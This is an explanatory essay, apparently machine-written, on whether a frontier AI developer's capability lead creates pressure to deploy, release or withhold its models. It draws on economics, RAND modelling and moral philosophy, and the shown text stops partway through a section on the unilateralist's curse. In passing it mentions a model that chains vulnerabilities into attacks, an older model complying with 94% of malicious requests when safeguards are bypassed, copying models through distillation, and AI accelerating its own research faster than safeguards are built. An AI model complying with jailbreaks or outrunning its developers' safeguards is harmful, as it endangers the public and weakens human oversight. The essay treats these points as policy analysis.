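# Does a frontier AI developer's capability lead create pressure to deploy?

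## What a capability lead is, and what pressure to use it would mean

A frontier AI developer is a company whose models are among the most capable. At the end of 2026, the American ones include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their closest foreign competitors are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. A developer that gets ahead can release its best model to the public, use it only in-house, sell it to a government or hold it back. One view is that being ahead pushes the company to use the model, because the advantage will not last. The opposite view is that a company with a comfortable lead is freer than its competitors to wait.

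### Measuring a lead in time

A capability lead is the time the nearest rival would need to match what the leader's best model can do now. The leader is the developer or state that is ahead, and a follower is one that is behind. Time is the useful unit because the dispute is about whether to delay deployment. A company considering holding back a model for three months needs to know whether a rival will have an equal one in two months or in ten.

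Most published comparisons measure a lead in units other than time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) describes a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models as near parity, using a figure from Stanford University's yearly AI Index. A gap like that could represent a week or a year, depending on how fast scores rise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month.

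Converting points into months is imprecise. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) have trailed the best closed ones by eight points and four months on average, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. The gap also depends heavily on how one defines it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, lists three ways to date the follower, which are against the leading model just above it in score, against the one just below it, or against a smooth trend line. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scores 152.7 in Epoch AI's table. The leading model just above that score, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, came out seven months earlier, and the one just below, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, came out more than eight months earlier.

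Ranking the same companies by compute, the processing power used to train and run models, can give a different order. Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, give xAI's Grok 4 more than seven times the training compute of GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scores about three points lower. Across countries, compute and capability are less closely linked than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Chinese models trail by only months. The newsletter Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* equates a tenfold American advantage in compute with a capability lead of about seven months.

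Revenue tracks capability even less closely, since it also depends on price, reliability and what customers want done. A company can earn a lot from a model that is months behind. In early December 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but found it less useful in many ways than its intelligence suggested, and kept working mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, several of the most popular models are Chinese, although Epoch AI warns that most Claude users probably don't use OpenRouter.

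### How large leads were in late 2026

The leading model changes often. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Before them, GPT-4 led for 352 days. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days.

These spells are for individual models, and a developer often overtakes itself. By Epoch's dates and scores, OpenAI held first place from 16 April to 18 November 2025 with four successive models, so the list shows its seven months in first place as four short spells. A model can also stay in first place after a competitor has matched it. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, still ranked first in June with 161.3 points. But Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, scores 161.0, and the difference is well within the margin of error. On this index, OpenAI's lead therefore lasted 47 days.

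Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At the end of that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei had a reason to stress how small the gaps are, since he was presenting a six-week training delay as a real sacrifice, but Epoch's figures fit his description.

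Most estimates put Chinese developers about half a year behind American ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. In April 2026, DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind the frontier. In July, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* judged that Moonshot's Kimi K3 still lagged the American models but suggested that China might be catching up. The newest estimate, in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, is six to seven months. ChinaTalk adds that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and methods as they appear, so the size of a lead depends partly on what the leader lets others see.

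An American developer therefore leads its nearest rival, which is nearly always another American company, by weeks or a few months, while American companies as a group lead China by half a year. Anthropic wants the lead over China to grow. Its policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), calls for measures that would lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

### What outsiders cannot see

Nearly all of these figures describe released models, so they can miss a lead held by an unreleased one. One example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks without human help. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted unsympathetically in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).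 OpenAI's models led Epoch's index from March to June, but Epoch's table has no score for Mythos. The public record therefore showed Anthropic behind at a time when, by Amodei's account, it was months ahead.

That account may overstate the company's lead. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model appeared only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. The release came less than three months after the start of February, and OpenAI must have had the model for some time before releasing it. The hidden lead was therefore probably short, at least in this field. A leading developer still has to guess how capable its rivals' unreleased models are.

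Benchmark scores can also overstate a model's ability, because developers can tune models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overestimates some models for this reason. Checks from inside the companies are rare, but Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview staff. According to WSOC-TV, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That rate can't establish a lead without the same figure for Google and OpenAI.

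A company acts on the lead it believes it has, so the pressure it feels is real even when it is wrong about its rivals.

### The steps of deployment

Deployment means putting a trained model to use, and it usually happens in stages. The first is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model for work that includes building the next one. The developer may then offer the model to selected customers. General release makes it available to any paying customer or to the public. Use by a government or its armed forces can begin before general release or long after it.

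What a company loses by waiting depends on which step it delays. In November 2026, Anthropic announced an experimental rule that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model internally for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The wait slows research, but customers don't notice it. Anthropic still put Fable 5.2 on general sale that month.

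Developers sometimes release the same model at two levels of access. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and TecAdmin notes that only organisations Anthropic has verified can buy it. Because Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, the only customers Anthropic loses by restricting Mythos 5.2 are those who need looser safeguards. In April, the difference in access was between two companies' models of similar strength in cyberattack. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public, while Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners.

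Governments can push a developer to deploy or hold it back. In April, according to Transformer, the White House was scrambling to get access to Mythos, which is pressure from a powerful customer rather than a competitor. A few months later, OpenAI obtained clearance from the US government before it released GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. Anthropic expects that a government in control of a model with a new military ability, such as autonomous targeting, could field it within weeks.

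### Pressure, temptation, obligation and racing

People who discuss these decisions often run four different things together.

A company with a capability lead is under pressure to deploy if it loses something by waiting, or believes it does. It can feel that pressure and still resist. Temptation is the attraction of what the company would gain by deploying. Suppose a model would earn a billion dollars if released this year and the same amount if released next year. The money is tempting in both years, but the company loses nothing by waiting, so it is under no pressure.

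An obligation is a reason to act that does not depend on the holder's own interest. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. One could argue that a company with such a tool has an obligation to share it with the people whose software is at risk, even if it makes no money from them. That would be a moral claim, and it could apply to a company under no commercial pressure.

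Racing means moving faster, or with less care, than one would if no rival existed. A developer can deploy without racing if it finishes every test it would have run anyway, and it can race without deploying by privately rushing the training of its next model. Anthropic's policy paper combines pressure and racing when it warns that companies in a close contest will probably feel more pressure to release products quickly and skip prudent safety measures. Companies might feel that pressure without skipping safety measures, so evidence of one is only indirect evidence of the other.

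### The test, and the argument in four premises

A frontier AI company has many reasons to deploy its product, and most of them have nothing to do with being ahead. To test whether its lead creates pressure to deploy, we can ask whether the pressure would be lower if the lead were smaller. Suppose the nearest rival were six weeks behind instead of six months, while the company's model, investors and customers stayed the same. If the pressure would fall, the lead was producing it. If the pressure would not change, it comes from something else, and if it would rise, the lead was reducing it.

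Pressure that any competitor would feel therefore does not count as pressure from a lead. Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, but shareholders want revenue from a company in third place as much as from one in first. DeepSeek described V4 as months behind the frontier when it released the model, so a frontier lead did not prompt that release. Anthropic's warning about close contests describes pressure that grows as a lead shrinks. The company uses that warning to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would benefit it, so the warning needs evidence from other sources.

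Researchers can compare a developer's conduct in months when it was ahead with its conduct in months when it was not. They can also vary the size of the lead in a formal model or a laboratory game, which they cannot do with a real company.

The argument that a lead itself creates pressure to deploy has four premises:

1. A lead offers gains that parity does not.
2. The gains shrink with waiting.
3. The holder is therefore pressed, or bound, to act.
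4. Nothing in the lead relieves that pressure.

The premise about gains concerns only what the leading developer can get because rivals cannot yet do the same. This includes the extra value of being the only developer able to find a certain class of security flaw, but not the money a model could make by writing good software even if rivals had equally good models.

If the gains from a lead shrink, the lead is a wasting asset, an advantage that declines with time whether or not anyone uses it. The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is the best-known historical case. The decline has to be in the gains themselves, because they could in principle outlast the lead or run out before it does.

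A company could be "pressed" to deploy by its own interest or "bound" to deploy by a duty to other people. Each claim needs separate support.

The argument needs the last premise because a lead might have two opposing effects. A six-month lead may give a company something to lose by waiting, but it may also make a six-week wait less damaging than it would be with a rival close behind. Anyone who concludes that leaders are under pressure because they lead has to show that the second effect is absent or too weak to offset the first.

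## Does a lead lose its value if it is not used?

A lead can add to the pressure to deploy or relieve it, depending on how much a developer earns from a month alone in front and how much it loses from a month behind.

### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a developer has finished a new model and is considering delaying its release by d months. Compared with a month when it and its nearest rival sell equally good models, the developer earns m more in a month when only it sells a model this good, and b less in a month when only the rival does. The rival releases its own model as soon as it has one, whatever the developer does.

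A developer whose lead is longer than the delay gives up m in each month it waits, so it loses m × d. A developer at parity loses b × d, because its rival is selling from the first day. If the lead is L months and shorter than the delay, the developer loses m until the rival arrives and b after that, which makes m × L + b × (d − L). A two-month delay then costs:

| | Six-month lead | One-month lead | Parity |
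|---|---|---|---|
| m = $100 million, b = $150 million | $200 million | $250 million | $300 million |
| m = $200 million, b = $100 million | $400 million | $300 million | $200 million |

Each extra month of lead changes the loss by m − b, until the lead is as long as the delay. Beyond that, extra lead makes no difference, so a company twelve months ahead loses the same as one six months ahead. A lead therefore adds pressure only if the company gains more from being ahead than it loses from being behind. When b is larger, the leader still loses $200 million, so it is under some pressure, though less than it would be without the lead.

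### What a month ahead earns and a month behind costs

No company publishes its m or b, but the share prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 contains some relevant evidence. Anthropic reported that more than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, so new models brought in about $4.5 billion a month. A month's delay would have cost much less than that, because most of those customers would have kept paying for the previous Claude, at least for a while. The figure is also weak evidence about the value of being first, since a second-place company's customers move to its newest model too.

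The change between two quarters is more useful. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, when it was holding back Mythos, its most capable model, and by 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi attributes the slowdown to Anthropic's models comparing less well in practice with the competition for a time, though he also mentions customers' worries about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Shareholders who had talked of a $2 trillion valuation in August lowered it to about $1.3 trillion. Two quarters at one company can't settle the matter, but they fit a small m and a large b better than the reverse, because Anthropic grew very fast without selling its best model and slowed down when rivals' products were better.

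Anthropic's own warnings also mostly concern falling behind. It told investors that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also said that releasing increasingly capable models is essential to attracting customers, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). These warnings deserve limited weight because companies going public commonly list a great many risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share listings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company has a legal reason to mention anything that might go wrong, so the warnings don't show how much Anthropic expects a delay to cost.

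How easily customers switch affects both m and b. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Many of them could cut or cancel their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*), and five customers supplied a quarter of revenue. If customers switch freely, a company gains them quickly when it is ahead and loses them quickly when it is behind, but neither effect lasts.

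Analysts at the data company PitchBook think customers are less mobile than that. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives benchmark leads a half-life of six to 12 months but predicts that switching costs will last, because businesses have built Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into their software pipelines and compliance procedures. If the analysts are right, a month alone in front can bring in customers who keep paying long after a rival has caught up. This is the best commercial case for a large m, but it also supports a large b, because a rival who is ahead for a month can sign up customers who are just as hard to win back.

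Traffic at Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to many AI models, shows both kinds of customer. Open models' share of its text rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August, so a lot of work moved within four months. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform.

Falling prices give some support to the idea that gains shrink with waiting. The research firm Morningstar calculates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, or by roughly 15% a month. A model released two months late may therefore sell for a quarter less. Part of the fall reflects lower running costs, which reduce the seller's loss. Falling prices also affect every seller of a delayed model, including those with no lead.

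The cost of training a model is no reason to release it sooner, because the developer has already spent that money and can't get it back by releasing in January instead of March. Future bills can create pressure to release. At the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and it must pay much of that whether or not customers come. A company with the same contracts but no lead would need the revenue just as badly, so this pressure doesn't depend on having a lead. Anthropic also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. The New York Times had earlier put its contracts at up to $807 billion over a decade. Spread evenly, that is $81 billion a year, so the cash would cover more than a year and a half of payments with no revenue.

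Investors have limited means of forcing a release because Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% the morning the six-week training delay made headlines. Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the delay as a cost, but acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day.

### Does a new model replace the developer's own sales?

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason for a market leader to be in less of a hurry than a newcomer in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A monopolist that releases a better product loses sales of its old one. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $300 million a month from its current model and would make $400 million from a new one. Releasing the new model would add only $100 million a month to its profit, while a newcomer with no current model would gain the whole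 $400 million. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that the monopolist may not be able to keep its old profit. If a rival brings out the better product first, the two companies will compete and prices will fall. Say each then makes $150 million a month. The incumbent would lose $250 million a month by letting the rival in, while the rival would gain only $150 million. The incumbent has the stronger reason to move first as long as a monopolist makes more than two competing companies make together.

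Gilbert and Newbery wrote about patents, which shut a rival out. A developer that releases an AI model doesn't stop rivals from releasing their own, as the three rival flagship releases of November 2026 showed. An early release can at most secure particular customers before a rival reaches them.

Which argument applies depends on how far behind the nearest rival is. If a developer is six months ahead and considers a two-month delay, Arrow's argument applies for the whole delay, because the old model will keep selling in the meantime, which makes m small. If the developer is only one month ahead, Gilbert and Newbery's argument applies by the second month, when the rival's release will take existing sales as well as new ones, and b is large. Both arguments therefore point towards the first row of the table, where a longer lead reduces the pressure to deploy.

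Arrow's effect is weaker in a market that is growing fast. Anthropic reports that a group of customers that spent $100 a year ago now spends about $900, so new models can't simply be replacing sales of older ones.

### Can a lead grow if the leader uses it?

The illustration assumes that a lead runs out. If using a lead extends it, a delay also reduces the leader's future advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models this possibility for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the work humans can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its gains feed back into its lead so strongly that the follower can't restore the balance.

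Sytsma models two blocs, which could also be two countries, and follows the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. Deployment here means how far AI does productive work across the economy, which is broader than one company's decision to release a model. The leader starts with a temporary advantage of three, six, 12 or 24 months. Once that has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z follow two equations (with some of the symbols simplified here):

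yearly change in x = a × x + β × z

yearly change in z = ρ × x + c × z

If followers tend to catch up, a and c are negative. At a value of −0.14, half the gap disappears in five years. β is the rate at which deployment improves the technology, through data and experience, and ρ is the rate at which better technology widens deployment. When a and c are both negative, the gaps still grow if β × ρ is greater than a × c, because use and improvement then reinforce each other faster than the follower can catch up. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and c are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead fades because β × ρ is 0.005 and a × c is 0.0625. In another, a and c are −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, so β × ρ is 0.81, a × c is 0.04, and the lead grows.

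Hardware can also make a lead grow. The richer bloc spends part of its extra income on chips and data centres, runs more AI on them, learns from that use and earns more again. A shortage of hardware slows the leader down, but it can also protect the leader if the follower is too poor to build as fast. Finally, better AI may speed up AI research so much that the technology gap widens by itself, which is often called an intelligence explosion.

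Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values. The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs. The length of the initial lead had little effect on how often the gap closed, but it did affect how large the gap became. When investment responded quickly, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, compared with 62% of runs with a 24-month head start.

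These shares depend heavily on the values Sytsma chose to try. The runs drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight had a positive value, which is enough to make the gap grow. The top of the range assumes that a quarter of the leader's speed-up in software progress remains after others imitate it. Sytsma acknowledges that there is no empirical precedent for β and ρ, and presents the results as a description of possible pressures, explicitly not as a forecast.

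Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included AI that sped up its own improvement, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and only two came from the loop between deployment and learning alone. Extreme gaps took a median of about ten years to develop with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, according to Sytsma's essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which has the same title as the report. So the model offers little support for the idea that a leader must sell widely to keep its lead, and more for the idea that it must use its AI for research.

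No leader in the model chooses to wait, so Sytsma doesn't measure what a leader would lose by waiting. The model also excludes the main reasons for waiting, because it assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, that it works reliably, and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it.

Reinvestment also works differently between companies than between blocs. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, so sales help pay for hardware. But a follower doesn't have to settle for less hardware if it can get enough money elsewhere. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November, and Google and Meta can pay for chips out of their advertising income even when their models are behind.

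Epoch AI's record shows frequent changes in first place rather than one company pulling away, which suggests that leads among American companies are not yet compounding. The record is also evidence against the claim that a few months in first place are enough to keep a company there. But a company could still be building a slower advantage in customers or hardware that an index of model capability would miss.

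### Release can help rivals catch up

Releasing a model can shorten the lead that the release was meant to exploit. Once a model is on sale, a rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The rival doesn't need the original model's files or training data, and it can skip much of the work of working out how to produce good answers.

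Developers ban copying in their terms of use but can't fully prevent it. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules or commercial terms. That is roughly $2 billion out of about $33 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation, so copying accounts for an unknown part of it. Still, it shows that customers can do a lot of forbidden work before Anthropic cuts them off, and Anthropic keeps earning money from them while it investigates.

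If followers can catch up faster by copying a released model, a leader can delay release for a while without losing time alone in the market. Suppose, in line with ChinaTalk's estimates for Chinese developers, that a follower needs 13 months to match a model that stays secret, but only six months from release to match one that is on sale. A leader that releases immediately is alone in the market for six months. A leader that waits two months is alone from month two to month eight, which is also six months. Waiting delays its revenue and may lower the prices it can charge, but it doesn't shorten its time alone in the market unless the delay is longer than seven months.

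This calculation works only against a follower that depends on copying. An American rival with its own research programme may be two months from an equally good model whether or not the leader releases anything. Once that rival releases its model, the follower can copy it instead. A company that holds back alone therefore protects its lead over Chinese developers only until another American company sells a model as good.

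### Using the model without releasing it

A developer that uses its new model only in-house can still get some value from its lead, while keeping competitors from copying the model through its outputs. Meanwhile, it can keep selling its previous model. Holding the new model back also frees computing power for research, and that power can be scarce. Anthropic warns investors that it may not have enough to both train competitive models and serve its customers.

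The value of internal use depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to get AI to build better AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to three times according to Tech Trenches. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. This is the best outside evidence available, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR considered the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, who were still doing much of the work.

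A company that uses a new model only internally probably still gets much of its lead's value for research, but it gives up the extra sales and whatever it would learn from customers. It also loses less by delaying release and more by delaying internal use. Suppose research goes 20% faster with a new model than with the last one. Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research would then set research back about three days. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic wants Congress to require of every leading developer, would set it back 12 to 18 days.

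Amodei has proposed a law that would let regulators block internal deployment as well as commercial release, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. One reason to limit internal use appears in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company warns that using AI to speed up its research may advance its models faster than it can develop safeguards for them, as reported in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Withholding a model from customers therefore shifts the pressure to internal use, where haste could be at least as dangerous.

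Much of that pressure would exist without a lead. A company in third place also loses research time if it doesn't use its own best model. The leader loses something extra only if a better model lets it pull further ahead, as in Sytsma's runs with a positive a. The frequent changes in first place suggest that this had not happened by mid-2026, but they are a weak guide to the future because AI's role in the research is growing quickly. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August.

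Rivals and regulators would also find it harder to notice a company giving in to this pressure. A product launch is public, but Anthropic has not said that anyone outside the company checks its 14-day wait. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic has also not promised to publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

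## Does being able to do what others cannot oblige a developer to do it?

Even if a capability lead lets a developer delay release without losing much money, it could still give the developer a moral duty to release its model. If the model can find tumours or software flaws that no other system can, some people will suffer during the delay because nobody else can help them.

### The case for a duty to deploy

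*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), by the philosopher Peter Singer, gives the best-known argument for a duty to help strangers. Singer argues that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. His principle is that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. On this view, a company that withholds a useful model does wrong by letting harm happen, even though it didn't cause it.

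The duty Singer described applies even when other people could also help. A bystander still has a duty to save a drowning child when the other bystanders are doing nothing. But it matters whether the others are about to act, because the child is no worse off if you stay on the bank while someone else pulls them out.

This makes the length of a lead important. Suppose a new model would save 1,000 lives a month (an invented figure), its developer is considering a two-month delay, and the nearest rival will release an equally good model as soon as it has one. If the developer is six months ahead, the delay leads to 2,000 deaths that an immediate release would have prevented. If it is one month ahead, the delay leads to 1,000, because the rival's model would save just as many lives from the second month. At parity, the delay leads to no additional deaths. Losing customers to a rival is a commercial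 loss but not a moral one, because patients benefit equally from either company's model. A longer lead can therefore reduce the commercial pressure to release and increase the moral pressure.

The case is stronger when attackers will eventually get the same tool. Firefox's makers fixed bugs with Claude Mythos Preview, which shows what defenders can do with a head start. Defenders have only until attackers get an equally good model to prepare, and each month of delay leaves them less time. The leader also can't be sure when that time will end. Chinese developers often release models with dangerous abilities as open weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

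However, this argument supports giving the model to defenders, as Anthropic did with selected partners. General release would give it to attackers at the same time. The argument is also stronger for software than for other fields, because fixing a flaw stops later attackers from using it too. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, so a head start there might achieve much less.

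A third argument is that a responsible actor with a capability lead should set the terms for AI's use before a less responsible one can. In *2028*, its paper on competition with China, Anthropic writes that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" because the countries where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use. In Anthropic's view, deployment matters as well as development because China could make up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster in its economy and security services and by selling them cheaply abroad.

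Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers would be worse holders of a capability lead. In 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers published any safety test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found that an older DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common way to bypass safeguards, while American models complied with 8%.

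Even if Anthropic is right about China, its conclusion is about which countries lead. Democracies would keep the same lead if Google, rather than Anthropic, deployed an equally good model. With Chinese developers about half a year behind, one American company can wait several weeks without letting China go first. Anthropic also asks mostly for government action to protect the lead, such as tighter chip controls, which gives no company a reason to release sooner.

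Anthropic's concern about distillation is a reason against release, since Chinese developers can't copy a model they can't access. Anthropic also says the longer lead it wants would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules, so it treats a lead as time to prepare rather than a reason to hurry.

### The case that power obliges restraint

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that technological power creates a duty of care. He wrote about what he called the new tasks of ethics in *Technology and Responsibility* (1973) and developed his answer in a book, *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Older ethics mostly concerned how people treat others living nearby at the same time. Modern technology can do lasting damage, which its users often can't predict, to people far away or not yet born. Jonas compared the resulting responsibility to a parent's responsibility for an infant. The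 parent is responsible because the infant is in the parent's power, and the infant owes nothing in return.

Jonas's central rule was to act only in ways that are compatible with genuine human life continuing on Earth. When predictions conflict and the stakes are that high, he wanted decision-makers to give more weight to the bad prediction than to the good one. He thought people may gamble with what belongs to them, but not with the existence of humanity for the sake of an improvement. In an earlier essay on medical experiments, he called progress an optional goal.

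Jonas and Singer disagree most on this point. Singer would compare the lives a model could have saved during a delay with the lives the delay protects. Jonas would not accept a risk to humanity's survival for any number of hoped-for improvements.

Jonas's rule applies to few releases, though. A model that is slightly better at spreadsheets doesn't threaten anyone's survival, so withholding it needs some other justification. The rule also gives no clear answer if waiting could be catastrophic too, for example by letting an authoritarian government lead in AI, which Anthropic describes as a potential catastrophe. The duty depends on what a model can do, not on whether its developer is ahead, so if a rival matched the leader's model, both companies would have the same duty of restraint.

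### When a sense of duty is misleading

Philosophers commonly hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. It doesn't follow that people ought to do whatever they can. The planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan criticised that mistake in *The triumph of technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"* (1967). Madeleine Albright came close to making it when she asked Colin Powell what the point was of having a superb military that America couldn't use.

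In *The Triumph of Technology*, Ozbekhan proposes establishing norms before assessing what is feasible, so that expediency no longer determines policy. An AI developer could apply this by setting the conditions for release before it trains a model, when nobody at the company has an impressive result to show the public yet.

*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints testimony in which Oppenheimer describes how he had seen people come to believe they ought to do something because they could. Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, was speaking in April 1954 at a hearing about his security clearance. In 1949, a committee he chaired had advised the US government against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. He testified that the members had objected because they did not like the weapon, not because they thought it was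 impossible.

By early 1951, physicists had much better ideas for building a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer said that people who come across a "technically sweet" idea simply pursue it, and leave the argument about its use until they have made it work. He found it hard to imagine that the committee's 1949 report would have had the same tone if the committee had known then what it knew by 1951. Its later reports did not mention the moral and political issues, though nobody had answered the moral objection.

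Oppenheimer was defending himself, so he had a reason to make his change of mind sound natural. He was also talking about building a weapon, whereas a developer with a finished model has already had its technical success. But he said something similar about use, recalling that people at Los Alamos had always assumed the military would use the atomic bombs if it needed them.

Staff at an AI company could likewise mistake excitement about their model for a duty to share it. They can check by asking whether they would be just as eager for a rival to release the same model, since patients or defenders would benefit equally.

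### Testing the duty

A company has a duty to deploy a model only if using it would do more good than harm, waiting would not be better, and the decision is the company's to make.

The good a model does is harder to measure than the good of saving a drowning child. Anthropic can count the bugs that Firefox's makers fixed, but nobody knows how many of them an attacker would have found. Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and warns that AI will overload the system unless governments reform it. If regulators are already the bottleneck, releasing a model two months earlier may add to their backlog without getting any medicine to patients sooner.

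Waiting can do good if the developer uses the time to look for faults. Suppose a model does 100 units of good a month, so a two-month wait forgoes 200. If two months of tests have a 5% chance of catching a fault that would do 10,000 units of harm, they prevent 500 units on average, and the developer should wait. If the chance is 1%, they prevent only 100, and the developer should release the model. Two well-meaning developers could reach opposite conclusions because of one probability that neither knows well. The case for waiting is weaker if the developer can withdraw the model as soon as a problem appears, and stronger for open weights, which nobody can withdraw after release.

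A lead makes the choice between releasing a model and waiting more important, but it doesn't determine which is right. Waiting denies people a benefit only if no rival supplies it in the meantime, and it prevents harm only if no rival releases a model with the same fault. A company six months ahead can therefore do more good by releasing than a company one month ahead, and it can also prevent more harm by waiting.

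Amodei doubts that companies should have the final say. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments. He wants qualified outsiders to test the largest models for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government to have the power to block or reverse a release. That would limit his own company, but also its competitors.

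Singer's rescuer doesn't need permission to wade into the pond, because doing so endangers nobody else. A developer that releases a powerful model puts other people at risk without their agreement. It is fair to reply that a company has no better right to decide that patients and defenders should go without the model, but it can usually reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to release.

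### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why a company takes a risk by trusting even its own careful judgement when several groups can take the same action. In their model, everyone wants to do what is best for the world, but each estimates the value of the action with some random error. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

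Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each capable developer has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If N developers make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 10%, the results are:

| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one wrongly does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
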